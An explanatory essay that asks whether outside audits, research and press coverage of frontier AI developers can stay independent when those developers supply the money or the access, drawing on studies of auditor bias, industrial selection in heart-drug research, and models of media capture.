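# Can Outside Scrutiny of AI Developers Stay Independent When the Developers Pay for It?

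## What counts as independent scrutiny of an AI developer?

Third-party scrutiny of an AI developer is examination by people outside the company: reporters who investigate it, researchers who study its products, and assessors who test its models or inspect its safety practices. Outsiders do similar work in many industries, from food to accounting, but in AI the companies hold much of the evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from the firms that build it, and that the Trump administration has encouraged those firms to police themselves. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, made a related complaint that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI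 Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

Outsiders can correct this only if they can publish what a developer would rather keep quiet. Many of them now take money, computing power or privileged access from the same developers, or money from donors with a stake in the outcome.

### Which companies are frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the world's best on broad tests of capability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead uses the amount of computation in training, which is easier to measure. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶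 arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million.

In Illinois, one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but a very capable model trained with fewer can be exempt from the duties that attach to frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

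### Press coverage, research and formal assessment

Reporters work from documents, sources and questions put to the company. In a small example from May 2025, Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release with the company's 2023 safety policy. Anthropic had promised in that policy to define the next, higher level of safeguards before it reached this one, but the reporter could find no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the higher level. The reporter updated the article, noting that the original promise had been more specific. This reporting required no special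 access to a model, but it did require someone who had read the old policy and was willing to embarrass the company.

Research covers the studies that academics, nonprofit groups and independent specialists publish about how models behave and how they affect people. Researchers choose their own questions and often test a product with the same access as any customer. The line between researchers and developers is blurry because developers employ researchers too. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data. A scientist who works for one developer and tests another's model is an outsider to the second company, but also works for its competitor.

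Formal assessment is the most structured kind of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring the properties of a model or a company, and verification as confirming a particular claim. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party that gives others assurance about a company's claims or its compliance with a standard. Brundage and colleagues do not count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some distance from the product teams. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from a larger market for assessments.

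Developers commission much of this work themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: outside teams run their own tests on a model before its release, specialists review the company's methods, or subject experts try the model on tasks from their field and rate how well it helps. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says the purpose is to confirm the company's safety claims, make its methods more robust and supplement its expertise, but does not mention finding the company at fault. Assessors have begun to examine companies as well as models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the Berkeley nonprofit METR, examines the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

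Most of this remains voluntary. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties, which the law firm Latham & Watkins distinguishes from a duty to undergo an audit. Illinois was the first state to require audits of large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Under the Illinois law, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check, among other things, whether the developer has followed the safety framework it wrote.

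Independent scrutiny depends on who chooses the tests as much as on who runs them. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note that the distinction between designing an evaluation and running one is not always clear. They compare four possible designers: government, government working with contractors, third parties on grants, and the AI company. If an outside assessor runs only the company's own tests, the company still makes the most important judgement, which is what tests to run.

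### Conflict of interest and independence

A person has a conflict of interest when their duty to report truthfully pulls against a benefit they stand to gain or lose. The Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026) similarly defines a conflict of interest in research as an influence that competes with objective reporting and evaluation, and it distinguishes actual conflicts from perceived ones. The term describes a person's position, so an assessor who hopes for a second contract has a conflict from the day they receive the first, even if their report is honest.

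Institutions, like people, can have conflicts of interest. AAHRPP, which accredits research organisations for how they protect human subjects, expects an organisation's definition of institutional conflicts of interest to cover licensing income, investments, the financial interests of senior administrators, and gifts from a donor with an interest in the research.

Someone is independent in fact if the funder has not influenced the work, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider would see no sign of such influence. Readers can inspect contracts, donor lists and shareholdings, but not whether money affected someone's judgement. So a laboratory may take a developer's fee, report exactly what it found and still look compromised, while a group that refuses all fees may look independent even though its director owns shares in the developer. Shares in a rival, or a grant from a philanthropist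 who hopes for alarming results, would also create a conflict of interest, but one that favours harsh findings.

### The forms dependence takes

Commercial funding means money, or anything else of monetary value, from a firm with a business interest in the result. Journalists, researchers and assessors receive it in several ways, and access can constrain them even without payment.

- Fees pay for a particular piece of work. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, a limit that is hard to respect when there are so few frontier developers to work for.
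- Licence payments go to publishers. Under a licensing deal an AI developer pays to use a publisher's articles, for training models or for answering users' questions, and the publisher's newsroom may be covering that developer at the time.
- Advertising gives a publication income that the advertiser can move elsewhere at short notice.
- Grants support a person or programme, usually with no product due in return. Developers make them, as OpenAI did for research on democratic input into AI, and so do foundations. Philanthropy has filled much of the gap in funding for outside assessment, though unpredictably and in insufficient amounts, according to Tech Policy Press.
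- Free computing usually comes as credits for running the developer's models. OpenAI offers these as an alternative or a supplement to cash. A study may need thousands of runs, so the credits can decide whether it happens.
- Equity gives the holder a direct stake in the developer's value. Many AI experts own some, often from earlier jobs, and former staff of a private company cannot always sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.
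- Access means the models, internal data or interviews without which the work cannot be done. METR lives on donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, Chan and Huamani report, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

Illinois lawmakers barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but they allowed a developer to pay its auditor if the payment does not depend on the result. OpenAI likewise promises that its payments to assessors do not depend on their results. Brundage and colleagues think this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable finding.

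### What acting as a check requires

An outsider's work restrains a developer only if the outsider can find a fault, is willing and free to publish it, and is believed. Somebody must also be able to act on the finding.

Finding a fault takes skill and access. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators have only an ordinary customer's access, which is of little use for a model that the company runs only internally. In METR's exercise with the four developers, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Access this deep normally depends on the developer's goodwill.

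An assessor's willingness to criticise a developer is easiest to see when it publishes criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected in particular to the small sample and loose questions of a staff survey behind that conclusion. This is an adverse finding, meaning a published result that the scrutinised firm would prefer not to see. The case shows that an assessor with access can publish criticism, but not how many milder criticisms assessors soften or drop. Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor who spoke at the Stanford workshop, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the obstacles that AI auditors face.

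Even a willing assessor may not be free to publish what it finds. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts it has released, results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and publishing them requires its written approval. Anthropic redacted passages of METR's November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR acknowledging that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the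 details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but outsiders cannot test it because they cannot see the passages.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Readers can believe a finding because they have checked the evidence or because they trust whoever reports it. When the evidence is secret, they can rely only on trust, so the appearance of independence matters most in the assessments with the deepest access.

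Someone then has to act on the findings, whether a regulator, a customer, an investor or the company's own board. When Obsolete published its article, no binding federal law covered frontier models, and the reporter obtained replies and clarifications. The Illinois law goes further by requiring a developer to publish a redacted audit report and send that version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that neither has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. An official may therefore learn that an auditor found a serious deviation, but not exactly what it was.

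### How much a clean report is worth

A hypothetical example shows how dependence on the developer can weaken scrutiny. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models have a serious fault before any outside examination. An independent assessor reports 80% of the real faults and raises false alarms about 5% of the sound models. A second assessor is equally skilled but reluctant to offend the developer, and so reports a fault only when the evidence is overwhelming. This assessor reports 30% of the real faults and raises false alarms about 1% of the sound models.

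| Out of 1,000 models | Independent assessor | Reluctant assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, adverse report | 160 | 60 |
| Faulty, clean report | 40 | 140 |
| Sound, adverse report | 40 | 8 |
| Sound, clean report | 760 | 792 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean report | 40 in 800, or 5% | 140 in 932, or about 15% |
| Chance of a fault after an adverse report | 160 in 200, or 80% | 60 in 68, or about 88% |

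A clean report from the independent assessor cuts the chance of a fault from 20% to 5%. A clean report from the reluctant assessor cuts it only to about 15%, so the reader learns little from it. An adverse report from the reluctant assessor, who hates to give offence, is slightly stronger evidence than one from the independent assessor, raising the chance of a fault to 88% rather than 80%. Dependence therefore weakens reassurance more than criticism, but it makes criticism much rarer. The reluctant assessor misses 140 of the 200 faulty models, while the independent one misses 40.

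The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that a fault is either there or not, that every assessment ends in a published report, and that readers know each assessor's habits. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A reader who mistakes the reluctant assessor for the independent one will put the chance of a fault at 5% after a clean report, when it is really three times that. If the developer can also suppress adverse reports, and outsiders never learn that an assessment took place, they can't infer anything from the absence of a report.

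The reluctant assessor's criticism is stronger evidence only if reluctance reduces false alarms by a larger proportion than true ones. If false alarms stayed at 5%, an adverse report would raise the chance of a fault to only 60%. A clean report would leave it at about 16%, so reluctance would still weaken clean reports more than adverse ones.

The same method works for an assessor with a motive to find fault, such as one funded by a rival developer. If this assessor reports 95% of real faults but also raises false alarms about 30% of sound models, an adverse report raises the chance of a fault to only about 44%, while a clean report lowers it to below 2%.

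## How can money shape findings without anyone giving orders?

Money can bias published findings even when no funder asks for anything and every researcher is honest. It can affect who has the means to do research, which questions they ask, how they design their studies and which results they publish. It can also influence how they interpret ambiguous evidence, and make them afraid of losing future funding or access.

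### A case from heart medicine

In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. They argue that drug companies' money helped build the mistaken consensus without corrupting any researcher.

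The companies began by choosing whom to fund. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who first proposed the theory, had warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and the researchers around him counted deaths, which took years. The companies approached researchers like Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who measured whether a drug suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

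The researchers brought a study design with them. A short trial that measured only heartbeats could make a drug look like a success even if it steadied the heart but killed some patients later, without anyone falsifying anything. Design can also help a sponsor in less dramatic ways, such as when a company compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues examined 192 published trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and recorded each trial's blinding, sample size and source of funding.

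Money also influenced which questions were discussed. The manufacturers convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting cardiac deaths would be unreasonably expensive, another criticised Lown's system for grading patients by risk, and Morganroth explained how to analyse heartbeat data. Researchers with other views attended but did not present. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of a similar narrowing in AI, where outsiders mostly evaluate models on the companies' terms. A developer might invite specialists to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and receive an entirely accurate report, but invite nobody to study how the product affects lonely teenagers.

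Funders can also influence which results reach readers. If a company pays for ten trials, four turn out in its favour, and it publishes those four and one other, readers see four favourable trials out of five. The James Lind Library lists publication bias among the reasons doctors took so long to discover that the heart drugs were lethal. OpenAI's approval of what its assessors publish involves more than a technical check. METR disclosed in June 2026 that the company's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if such reviewers change nothing, an author who knows they will read the draft may choose milder words.

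### Industrial selection

In 1986, after years of work with industry, Morganroth recommended much the same methods as he had in 1978. The money instead changed how much he and like-minded colleagues could publish. They became influential, wrote textbooks, organised symposia and sat on FDA advisory panels, and their quick measure became the default even among cardiologists who took no industry money. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. It is a selection effect, a bias that comes from who gets funding or a job, without anyone changing what they believe or say.

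Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which money cannot sway researchers unconsciously, as a sceptic might say it swayed the cardiologists. Twenty simulated researchers repeatedly choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Giving nothing is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. Each researcher tests whichever option currently looks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Researchers measure success in different ways, some of which make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

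The company funds only researchers whose methods overstate the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money only lets them run more trials, for example 20 per round on top of the usual 50 to 100, and doesn't directly change their beliefs. Even small amounts of funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made it less likely still. When everyone measured success the same way, industrial selection did not occur, because the company had no methods to choose from that overstated the drug's success. The simulation shows that selection alone can mislead a community of honest researchers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

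As a simpler example, suppose the maker of a harmful product funds 100 groups to study it. Fifty groups use a sensitive method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use an insensitive method that detects it 20% of the time. After each round, the company renews funding only for the groups that found no harm. On average, the results are as follows.

| Round | Groups using the sensitive method | Groups using the insensitive method | Studies that find harm | Share that find harm |
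|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 16 of 50 | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 8 of 34 | about 24% |

Someone who counted the studies would conclude that the evidence of harm was fading, even though nobody has changed their mind and each method works as well as it did at the start. With more rounds, the share of studies that find harm approaches 20%, the detection rate of the insensitive method. A company that could recognise that method in advance, and funded only the groups that used it, would bring the share to 20% at once.

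As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, the effect depends on the groups using different methods. If all 100 groups used the same method and it detected the harm half the time, the company would drop about 50 after the first round, and half of the rest would still find harm in the second.

The same arithmetic applies to a rival developer or a philanthropist who renews funding only for groups that found harm. The share of studies that find harm then rises from 50% to 68%, and to about 76% after another round. In this example the harm is real, so this selection moves the published record closer to the truth. If the product were safe, the same selection would raise the share of false alarms.

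Other funders can soften this effect or make it worse. If the 50 groups dropped after the first round carry on with other funding at a quarter of their former output, 39% of all second-round studies find harm, rather than 32%. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their simulation, and it funded the most productive researchers. Industry money had made researchers whose methods favored industry more productive, so they received a disproportionate share of the agency's money, and the community became less accurate. When the agency ignored industry-funded trials, its grants made the community more accurate. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

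### How honest people read ambiguous evidence

Holman and Bruner's simulated researchers are perfectly rational, but real researchers may interpret evidence in ways that suit them. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that honest accountants do bad audits for this reason. Accounting often calls for judgement, auditors work closely with their clients, and people tend to discount facts that contradict the conclusion they want to reach.

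*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how small concessions could add up. An auditor might accept a practice at the edge of the rules one year. Objecting the next year would mean admitting an earlier mistake, so the auditor accepts something slightly worse. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are covering up together. This is a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in scandal, not a reconstruction of what happened.

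If the argument is right, the lack of an incriminating email proves little, because an auditor who is biased without knowing it has no corrupt plan to write down. This would also weaken a point the accounting industry made in 2000, when US regulators held hearings on auditor independence. The industry pointed out that nobody had shown that an auditor's consulting work for a client had tainted a single audit of that client.

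Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five difficult cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The first group's own valuations were also more favorable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

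A few words on a questionnaire had an effect even though the consent form mentioned bias and the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction and closure. But the investor's auditors also had to say whether the company was a good investment, so the two groups had different tasks as well as different employers.

The second experiment put 112 people into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company and each had an adviser. Everyone read the same information. The advisers reported to their clients and then gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a bonus if it came close to the valuation by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. On average, advisers on each side believed their role had shifted their figure by less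 than $1 million. Some advisers received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business from the client, but the form of payment made no significant difference to the private figures.

In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. The gap shrank but remained, with averages of $16.5 million for sellers' advisers and $11.3 million for buyers' advisers. Advisers who had chatted with their client were not significantly more biased than those who had never met theirs. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, spread over six conditions, so a modest effect of pay or friendship could easily have gone undetected.

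Advisers paid a flat fee still favoured their own side, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on rules against payment by result, like those of Illinois and OpenAI. However, the advisers had just been helping one side in a negotiation, had seen their client's own valuation first, and did not risk prosecution for fraud. An assessor whose only job is to judge may find it easier to be neutral.

Colleagues may also help auditors stay objective. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, set out to challenge the claim in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that auditors cannot psychologically stay objective under existing arrangements. In each of 44 pairs of students, one played an auditor who had to guess how much the other, playing a manager, was stealing. When managers could send reassuring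 messages and behave well in the early rounds, auditors trusted them too much and managers stole more. The extra trust disappeared when the auditors had met as a group and knew that whoever owed the most damages would be identified to the others.

Peer pressure keeps auditors honest only if their colleagues value catching fraud more than keeping the client. Moore and colleagues noted in 2006 that Arthur Andersen had an internal group to uphold its standards, but senior managers overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

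### Fear of losing access

An outsider that relies on the scrutinised firm for access (access dependence) has something to lose even when no money changes hands, as in METR's case. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who want to see a developer's future models may feel pressure to avoid adverse findings.

A developer can influence an assessor's report without threatening anyone. Suppose an assessor expects to examine five more of the developer's models, and believes a harsh report would raise the chance of being excluded from all five by 20 percentage points. A harsh report would then mean one fewer future examination on average. An assessor who thinks these examinations protect the public might soften the report just to avoid that loss.

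Accountants face a similar risk because clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, although concern for their reputation gives auditors a reason to remain critical. In AI, a researcher can lose access to a model without ever having had a contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Having a copy of the model doesn't always solve this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that the main difficulty with a model such as Meta's Llama 3.3 is whether evaluators have permission to test it.

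*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, a safe harbour, in which developers agree not to sue good-faith evaluators or suspend their accounts. This would protect researchers who test released products, but it would not require developers to give anyone access to unreleased models. The paper also reports that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations, so a developer that stopped inviting its harshest assessor would exclude a large part of the field. The remaining assessors would be more lenient on average, even if none of them had changed their standards.

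### Innocent selection, and how to recognise it

A funder and a researcher may already agree with each other. A company that believes its product is safe will look for scientists whose methods it respects, and scientists who distrust the industry may turn its money down. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) found this kind of sorting among 206 American forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would assess defendants in capital cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The eighteen averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 for the 140 who would work for either side or for the court.

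Sponsored researchers may therefore reach conclusions more favorable to their sponsors even though the money changed nobody's mind. The researchers are not corrupt in that case, but the published record is still skewed. In the example of the 100 groups, the evidence of harm shrinks whether the company is cynical or sincerely believes that the studies it stops funding were false alarms.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether money also changes judgement in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe that they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers chose each expert's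 side, so self-selection cannot explain the difference. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports a newer experiment that randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to the prosecution or defence side in a case of alleged child abuse. The two sides' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence side put more weight on evidence against the allegation. A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not reduce this difference. The side that hires an expert may therefore affect which evidence the expert stresses, even when it does not change the expert's overall conclusion.

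Outside the laboratory, investigators can look for selection or influence by following the same researchers over time. If funders are selecting researchers, each researcher's findings stay much the same while the mix of funded researchers changes. If money influences judgement, a researcher's findings shift after the funding starts. Morganroth's steady methods fit selection but don't rule out influence. Winkle, who also had industry funding, changed his approach after he saw signs of deadly side effects, and money may have made it easier for others not to change theirs.

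Surprising results help distinguish a like-minded funder from one that wants a particular answer. In the first round of the example, ten groups find harm with the insensitive method, and ten find none with the sensitive method. A company that trusted the insensitive method would keep the groups that used it, including those that found harm. A company that cared only about the result would drop those ten and keep the groups that found no harm with the sensitive method.

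The drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts after he had both identified the danger and begun much more rigorous studies. They may have objected to his findings or to his new methods, so his case does not show which kind of funder they were. To apply the test to AI developers or philanthropists, an investigator would need to know which grants, contracts and offers of access these funders ended, and what the recipients had found just before.

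## What does media theory predict about a press funded by the firms it covers?

An auditor answers to one client at a time, but a newspaper usually has many sources of income and competes with other newspapers for readers. Media theorists disagree about how much this protects its coverage from funders' influence. Some expect the press to go easy on powerful companies regardless of who funds it. Others think a company can soften coverage only if it pays nearly every outlet that has the story, or supplies a large share of an outlet's income.

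### The propaganda model

The economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky set out the propaganda model in their 1988 book *Manufacturing Consent*. Herman (2003) looks back on the model in *The Propaganda Model* and describes five filters that information must pass through before it becomes news.

- Ownership: wealthy people or larger companies own the main media and run them for profit.
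- Advertising: companies supply much of the income, and want their advertisements to appear in surroundings that help them sell.
- Sourcing: reporters lean heavily on governments and big business for information, partly because it is efficient.
- Flak: powerful organisations can punish coverage they dislike with lawsuits, complaints or withdrawn advertising.
- Ideology: in 1988 this meant anticommunism, and Herman later added faith in markets.

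A company that pays a newspaper may influence it in several ways at once. If the newspaper refused the money, it would escape only some of the pressure, because its reporters would still need the company as a source and the company's lawyers could still threaten them.

Herman and Chomsky called this a "guided market system" and rejected the idea of a conspiracy. Many people act separately, but they share assumptions, trust official statements or fear reprisals, and so their coverage leans the same way. Herman's example is that in the early 1980s the American media condemned Poland's communist government for cracking down on trade unions, but paid little attention when Turkey's anticommunist military government did so just as brutally. He also complains that journalists applied the phrase "junk science" to the chemical industry's critics and not to research the industry sponsored, an example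 closer to the case of a company with a risky product. On this account, journalists still cover a favoured company, but describe it in terms that suit it.

Critics called the model a conspiracy theory anyway. One reviewer, Carlin Romano, objected that Herman and Chomsky had not asked reporters why they wrote as they did. Herman replied that he and Chomsky had spoken to quite a few, and that reporters may not know where their biases come from. In the negotiation experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, advisers badly underestimated how far their role had shifted their own valuations, which gives some support to Herman's second point.

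The media scholar Daniel Hallin thought the model neglected professional standards, which give journalists a loyalty to something other than their employer. Herman accepted that these standards sometimes provide some autonomy. But he argued that newspaper owners had encouraged them and that they taught reporters to treat official sources as the credible ones.

Others found the model too deterministic, or pointed out that many Americans opposed their government's policy in Central America despite the coverage. Herman answered that the model describes how the media behave, not whether audiences believe them. He added that it is a first approximation and allows for real debate when elites disagree or when other groups organise. This answer is reasonable but makes the model harder to refute, because a defender can explain any critical coverage by finding a disagreement among elites. A fair test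 would first have to establish whether elites were united, and only then look at the coverage.

*The Legacy of Edward Herman* (2018) praises the propaganda model but notes a lack of evidence that its filters cause the coverage. In *The Propaganda Model and Black Boxes?* (Klaehn, Godler and colleagues, 2018), the model's leading proponents debate whether researchers need to observe the filters in operation. Herman thought journalists' intentions were unimportant and impossible to measure. That may be enough for a general criticism of the media, but an editor deciding whether to accept a company's money needs to know whether the bias comes from the money or from the reliance on company sources.

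### The price of silence

Economists who write about media capture, in which the press comes to serve those it should be watching, are more specific about the money. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model a politician who wants to hide evidence of bad performance. Several outlets have the evidence, and each can either publish it and share the extra audience with any others that publish, or accept a payment from the politician to keep quiet.

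The politician has to pay each outlet what it would gain from being the only one to run the story. If all the others have agreed to stay silent, an outlet that refuses the money gets the whole audience, so it will not accept less than that audience is worth. Let *a* be the value of having the story alone, *n* the number of outlets and *r* the value of re-election to the politician. Hidden payments are awkward to make, so suppose the politician must spend *τ* dollars to get one dollar to an outlet. Silencing every outlet costs *n* × *τ* × *a*, and the politician will do it only if that is less than *r*.

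The same arithmetic applies to a company. Suppose a story would cost the company $100 million, being the only outlet to publish it is worth $10 million, and the company spends $1.50 for each dollar an outlet receives. Silencing each outlet then costs $15 million, so the company would pay to silence six outlets, for $90 million, but not seven, for $105 million. If each outlet wanted compensation only for an equal share of the audience, silencing all of them would cost $15 million regardless of their number, and having more outlets would offer no protection.

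How hard it is to pay an outlet matters as much as how many outlets there are. Besley and Prat expect an outlet owned by a conglomerate to be easier to influence, because the payer can favour one of the owner's other businesses. An ordinary commercial contract would make payment easier still, since it gives both sides a respectable reason for it. But in this model a payment silences an outlet only if the outlet would lose it by publishing. A fixed fee that the outlet receives whatever it prints has no effect until the contract comes up for renewal.

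Besley and Prat also let outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. If a weaker outlet can find a story, the stronger ones have found it too, and the politician has too many outlets to pay. The politician therefore buys silence only from the outlets with the most investigative capacity, when they alone have the story. They note that Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, kept records of his bribes and paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

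Access can replace money as a way to influence the press. A president can promise an exclusive interview to outlets that keep quiet about embarrassing news, at little or no cost to the government. The promise works if the interview is worth more to an outlet than being the only one to break the story. Competition also weakens this kind of influence, because an "exclusive" shared by twenty outlets is worth little to any of them.

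In a further version of the model, politicians behave better when they expect the press to catch them. Countries with few scandals may therefore have either a very independent press that deters misconduct or a very pliable one that doesn't report it. A company's lack of bad press is ambiguous for the same reason.

The argument that having many outlets protects the press from capture assumes that one independent outlet can inform everybody. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, many people don't follow political news, so a politician can leave a few outlets independent and still win. Competition also makes outlets poorer, so their silence can be bought for less.

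More competition can then make capture cheaper, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each reader follows one outlet, the politician is safe if half the readers never hear the story, and an outlet's profit falls to a quarter when its readership halves.

| Number of outlets | Profit at stake for each | Outlets to silence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $16 million | 2 | $32 million |
| 8 | $4 million | 4 | $16 million |
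| 16 | $1 million | 8 | $8 million |

If profit fell only in proportion to readership, the total would stay at $32 million, so the result depends on small outlets making much less profit per reader. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite research by Julia Cagé in which a new competitor cut existing newspapers' circulation by nearly 20% and their revenue by 38% to 43%. Losses that large make Trombetta and Rossignoli's worry plausible. A company facing many struggling news sites might need to influence only the few that its customers and regulators read.

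### Dependence on technology companies

Media scholars have since extended the idea of capture to technology platforms. They distinguish material capture, through money or jobs, from cognitive capture, in which reporters come to see the world as their sources do. They have added infrastructural capture, in which a news organisation cannot keep operating without services from a company it covers. Google and Facebook, for example, have sent news sites much of their audience and supplied tools for writing stories and measuring readership. The historian Richard John has described an earlier case, in which Western Union secured coverage that suited its business from American newsrooms that depended on its telegraph lines.

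In *Capture Beyond the Platforms*, Sjøvaag, Ferrer-Conill and Olsen use Norway as a case to map who controls the undersea cables, data centres and cloud services that journalism runs on. They cite newsrooms' use of AI as one reason journalism's dependence on this infrastructure is growing. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues for closer attention to how newsrooms and platforms negotiate their reliance on each other.

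An editor can turn down a grant more easily than replace a search engine or a cloud provider, so dependence on a supplier may outlast any payment. But a newsroom can depend on a supplier and still cover it critically. A company with thousands of news customers may not watch what each one publishes, and threatening to cut one off would itself make news. The theory can identify who could apply pressure, but not whether they do or whether editors hold back in anticipation. It applies to an AI developer only as far as newsrooms would struggle to switch to a competitor's model.

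### When advertising protects a newspaper

The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker argued in 1994 that heavy reliance on advertising leads newspapers to slant the news towards advertisers' interests. *What Do the Papers Sell?* (Ellman and Germano, 2006) draws on Baker's cases, such as the cosmetics company Estée Lauder's refusal to advertise in the feminist magazine *Ms.* because it did not portray the kind of woman the company sold to. Baker also observed that advertisers seldom intervene directly and that media censor themselves far more often. When Ellman and Germano wrote, mainstream American newspapers generally earned 50% to 80% of their revenue from advertising.

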